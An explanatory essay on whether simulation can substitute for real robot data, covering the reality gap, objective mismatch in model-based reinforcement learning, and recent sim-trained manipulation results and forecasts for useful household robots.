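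Vedder's comparison with language models is imperfect because those models practice mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can run the real task exactly, while a simulated kitchen is only an approximation. Lee thinks this exactness is why language models improved so quickly in those areas. In an early test by Ranawaka and colleagues, policies that practiced in simulated scenes built from real ones improved on the tasks they had practiced but hardly at all on others. If that pattern holds, companies would have to build simulations for a very wide range of tasks.

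### The shortage of robot data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data and took less than a year to collect. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as the vision-language one would take 100,000 years to collect.

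This is a good illustration of the shortage but a poor forecast, because the rate of data collection can change. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. If robots collected one year's worth of data in the first year and the amount doubled annually, reaching that total would take about 17 years. Levine told Imbue in 2023 that the shortage had more to do with economics than with science, since robots that work on their own should collect data cheaply. It also isn't clear that a robot needs as much data as a language model.

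Simulation could easily produce that many hours. In OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025), Pulkit Agrawal, an MIT roboticist who favors simulation, says that three hours of simulation can yield 100 days of data. At that rate, 800 times faster than real time, a thousand simulations running at once could produce 100,000 years of data in about six and a half weeks.

Goldberg objects to the quality of that data. He considers simulation good enough for flying, walking and even backflips, but notoriously unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In the 2020 debates, Goldberg argued that sim-to-real research was not a waste, but the organizers assigned the sides, so this doesn't show that he changed his mind.

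Goldberg recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering to make robots useful at narrow tasks, then learning from the data the robots collect at work. For example, machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of robot data in four years. But data from sorting packages may not help much with cooking or folding laundry.

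### The case made by simulator builders

World Labs argues that experience and testing are now the main bottlenecks in robot learning, and that simulators can supply both. It notes that engineers already use simulation to develop aircraft, rockets and self-driving cars. It also presents its system as the first to transfer policies trained entirely in simulation across varied robots and tasks. *MolmoB0T* had reported real-world tests on two kinds of robot four months earlier, although its door-opening results on one were poor.

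In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues make a more modest case for simulation than World Labs does, although six of the twelve researchers work at NVIDIA, which develops simulators and sells the graphics processors they run on. They argue that human effort and hardware limit how much real data anyone can collect, so simulation is a great opportunity to add to it. But they also write that it is unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool in robotics. They leave open whether the work needed to make simulated data realistic would itself limit how much people can produce.

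World Labs and NVIDIA both profit if robot developers rely on simulation. But Levine's company profits if real robot data is decisive, and Goldberg's profits if engineering and working robots are decisive. Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest, which is a reason to check their claims against independent results.

### Can engineers close the reality gap?

Both sides in the 2020 debates called highly accurate simulation of reality a distant "pipe dream" for robotics. Aljalbout and colleagues also consider an exact copy of the real world unachievable. Part of the difficulty is computational. Höfer and colleagues note that calculating contact with friction is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on every problem as the number of contacts grows.

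Engineers can still narrow the gap a great deal for a particular task. World Labs shows a simulated robot and a real one packing a box with the same commands and getting closely matching results. But the company acknowledges that cables, packaging and tools deform in ways that simple models can't fully capture. Simulating one box-packing task accurately is much easier than building a simulator that is accurate for any object in a house.

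### Do they need to close it?

Simulators don't always need to match the real world closely. Policies for walking robots have worked on ground that their simulators couldn't represent. Truong and colleagues even got better policies for a real robot from a crude simulator that left out the legs than from detailed simulators. The crude simulator's policies also did better in simulated tests that included leg physics. In one such test, with a small four-legged robot, they succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with leg physics.

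But the simulator could leave out the legs only because the robot already had a walking controller. No equivalent controller exists for grasping arbitrary objects, so the result doesn't show that crude physics would be enough for grasping.

### Good controllers from wrong models

A more general reply to people who want accurate simulators is that a wrong model can still produce a good controller. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. They studied robots that learn a model of their own movements and then use it to choose actions. The learning step picks the model that best predicts the recorded data:

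$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{\phi}(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's internal numbers, and $p_\phi$ is the probability it gives to the next state $s'_i$ that followed state $s_i$ and action $a_i$. The control step then picks the actions with the highest predicted reward $r$ over the next $T$ steps:

$$a^{*}_{t:t+T}=\arg\max_{a_{t:t+T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\phi}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T}r(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

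The learning step doesn't use the reward, so an error in a situation the robot will never enter counts as much as an equal error when it is about to fall.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to lead to higher reward when the researchers measured accuracy on data from skilled behavior, but there was no clear trend when they measured it across all kinds of situations. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers have also often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

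In the same research, Lambert and colleagues showed that an accurate model can produce a bad controller. They took a good model of the cart and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller fail without making the model's predictions worse. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's measured accuracy rose slightly. The planned movements looked much the same except at one moment. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, warn that training can cause such failures without any deliberate attack, because it may lead a policy to the few situations where an accurate model is wrong.

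The reply is correct, but engineers still need to know which errors matter, and usually they can find out only by trying the controller on the real system. Lambert and colleagues improved learning from small datasets by giving more weight to data near the best path, but this required knowing that path in advance. Performance also fell when they used only data very close to the path, because the model was inaccurate once the cart strayed from it.

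The reply is also strongest for a single task. A model used only to balance a pole can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the balancing. A company that wants one simulator for thousands of household tasks can ignore far fewer errors, as the supporters of accurate simulation argued in 2020. The experiments took place entirely in simulation, with much simpler systems than a robot hand.

### Can simulation replace real data?

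Simulation can now replace real robot demonstrations for some tasks. *MolmoB0T* showed this for picking up and placing objects, and *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) extended it to a two-armed robot on wheels. Baik and Lee generated about 200,000 simulated demonstrations in 100 virtual houses, totaling 2,778 hours. They also ran the trained policy in other simulated homes and trained it further on 22,000 of those attempts, so that it would learn from the imperfect positions it reached.

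Baik and Lee compared this policy with versions of π0.5 trained further on 50 or 200 real demonstrations per task from one mock kitchen. They scored each attempt by the share of its subgoals that the robot completed. The simulation-trained policy averaged 54.4%, higher than π0.5 with 50 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 reached 67.8% in the mock kitchen, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The simulation-trained policy performed about as well in all three places. The tests in the pantry and home covered fewer tasks, and each policy had only 20 attempts in the home, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

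These results also bear on the 2020 argument about variety. Demonstrations from a hundred rented apartments might have worked as well as those from a hundred virtual houses, or better. But a research team can generate the houses on a computer, while recording in a hundred apartments would take a lot of time and money.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) compared simulated and real demonstrations for training humanoid robots to walk to an object and then handle it. The researchers trained the same pretrained robot model, GR00T N1.7, on each kind. On three real tasks, it succeeded 43.3% of the time with 100 simulated demonstrations per task and 46.7% with 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, it reached 66.7%. Simulated demonstrations were therefore nearly as useful as real ones in this test, and the team could make more of them. The comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done with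 800 real ones.

A policy trained in simulation can outperform policies trained on a little real data and still fail most of the time. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a policy trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. It did better than policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but it succeeded only 35% of the time. The policies it beat also had a different design, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

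None of these systems learned from simulation alone. MolmoBot and the policy from Baik and Lee both started from models trained on ordinary images and text. Baik and Lee also measured the real robot's movements to calibrate their simulator. *HyperSim* (2026) compares a policy trained from scratch with one built on π0 and concludes that pretraining makes simulated data much more useful. This fits Levine's view that simulation helps most once a model has already learned about the real world, but also suggests that, for picking up objects, a model can learn much of this from images and text, without any real robot data.

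### Does the gap delay useful robots?

Predictions of when robots will become useful vary widely. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Elon Musk expect humanoid robots to perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg thinks the shortage of data will slow progress. Levine told Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate was five years until robots can run a household on their own. He expects robots to improve mainly by working in the real world and learning from their mistakes, so his forecast doesn't depend on anyone closing the reality gap.

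Robots can already be useful in narrow jobs. Goldberg writes that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and that people step in when they do. The machines handled a hundred million packages in 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of roughly 99.4%. Höfer and colleagues describe 99.99% as production level, which would allow one drop every 19 hours, but customers evidently find the lower rate good enough when people are available to help.

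General-purpose policies are much less reliable than that, even when they learn from real robots. π0.5 failed most of its attempts to pick up and place objects in the comparison with MolmoBot, and in Baik and Lee's tests it completed less than a third of its subgoals in an unfamiliar pantry or home. An inaccurate simulator can't explain these failures, because π0.5 was trained on real data.

Simulation-trained policies also fail often inside the simulator. In *MolmoB0T*'s simulated tests with new houses and new objects, the main policy succeeded in an average of 64.1% of attempts across seven kinds of task, with about 1,000 attempts at each. Even if the real world behaved exactly like that simulator, the robot would still fail more than a third of the time. The reality gap probably delays robots that have to open unfamiliar doors or handle soft objects, but for much ordinary picking and placing,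 the larger obstacle now seems to be that the policies haven't fully learned the task, even in simulation.
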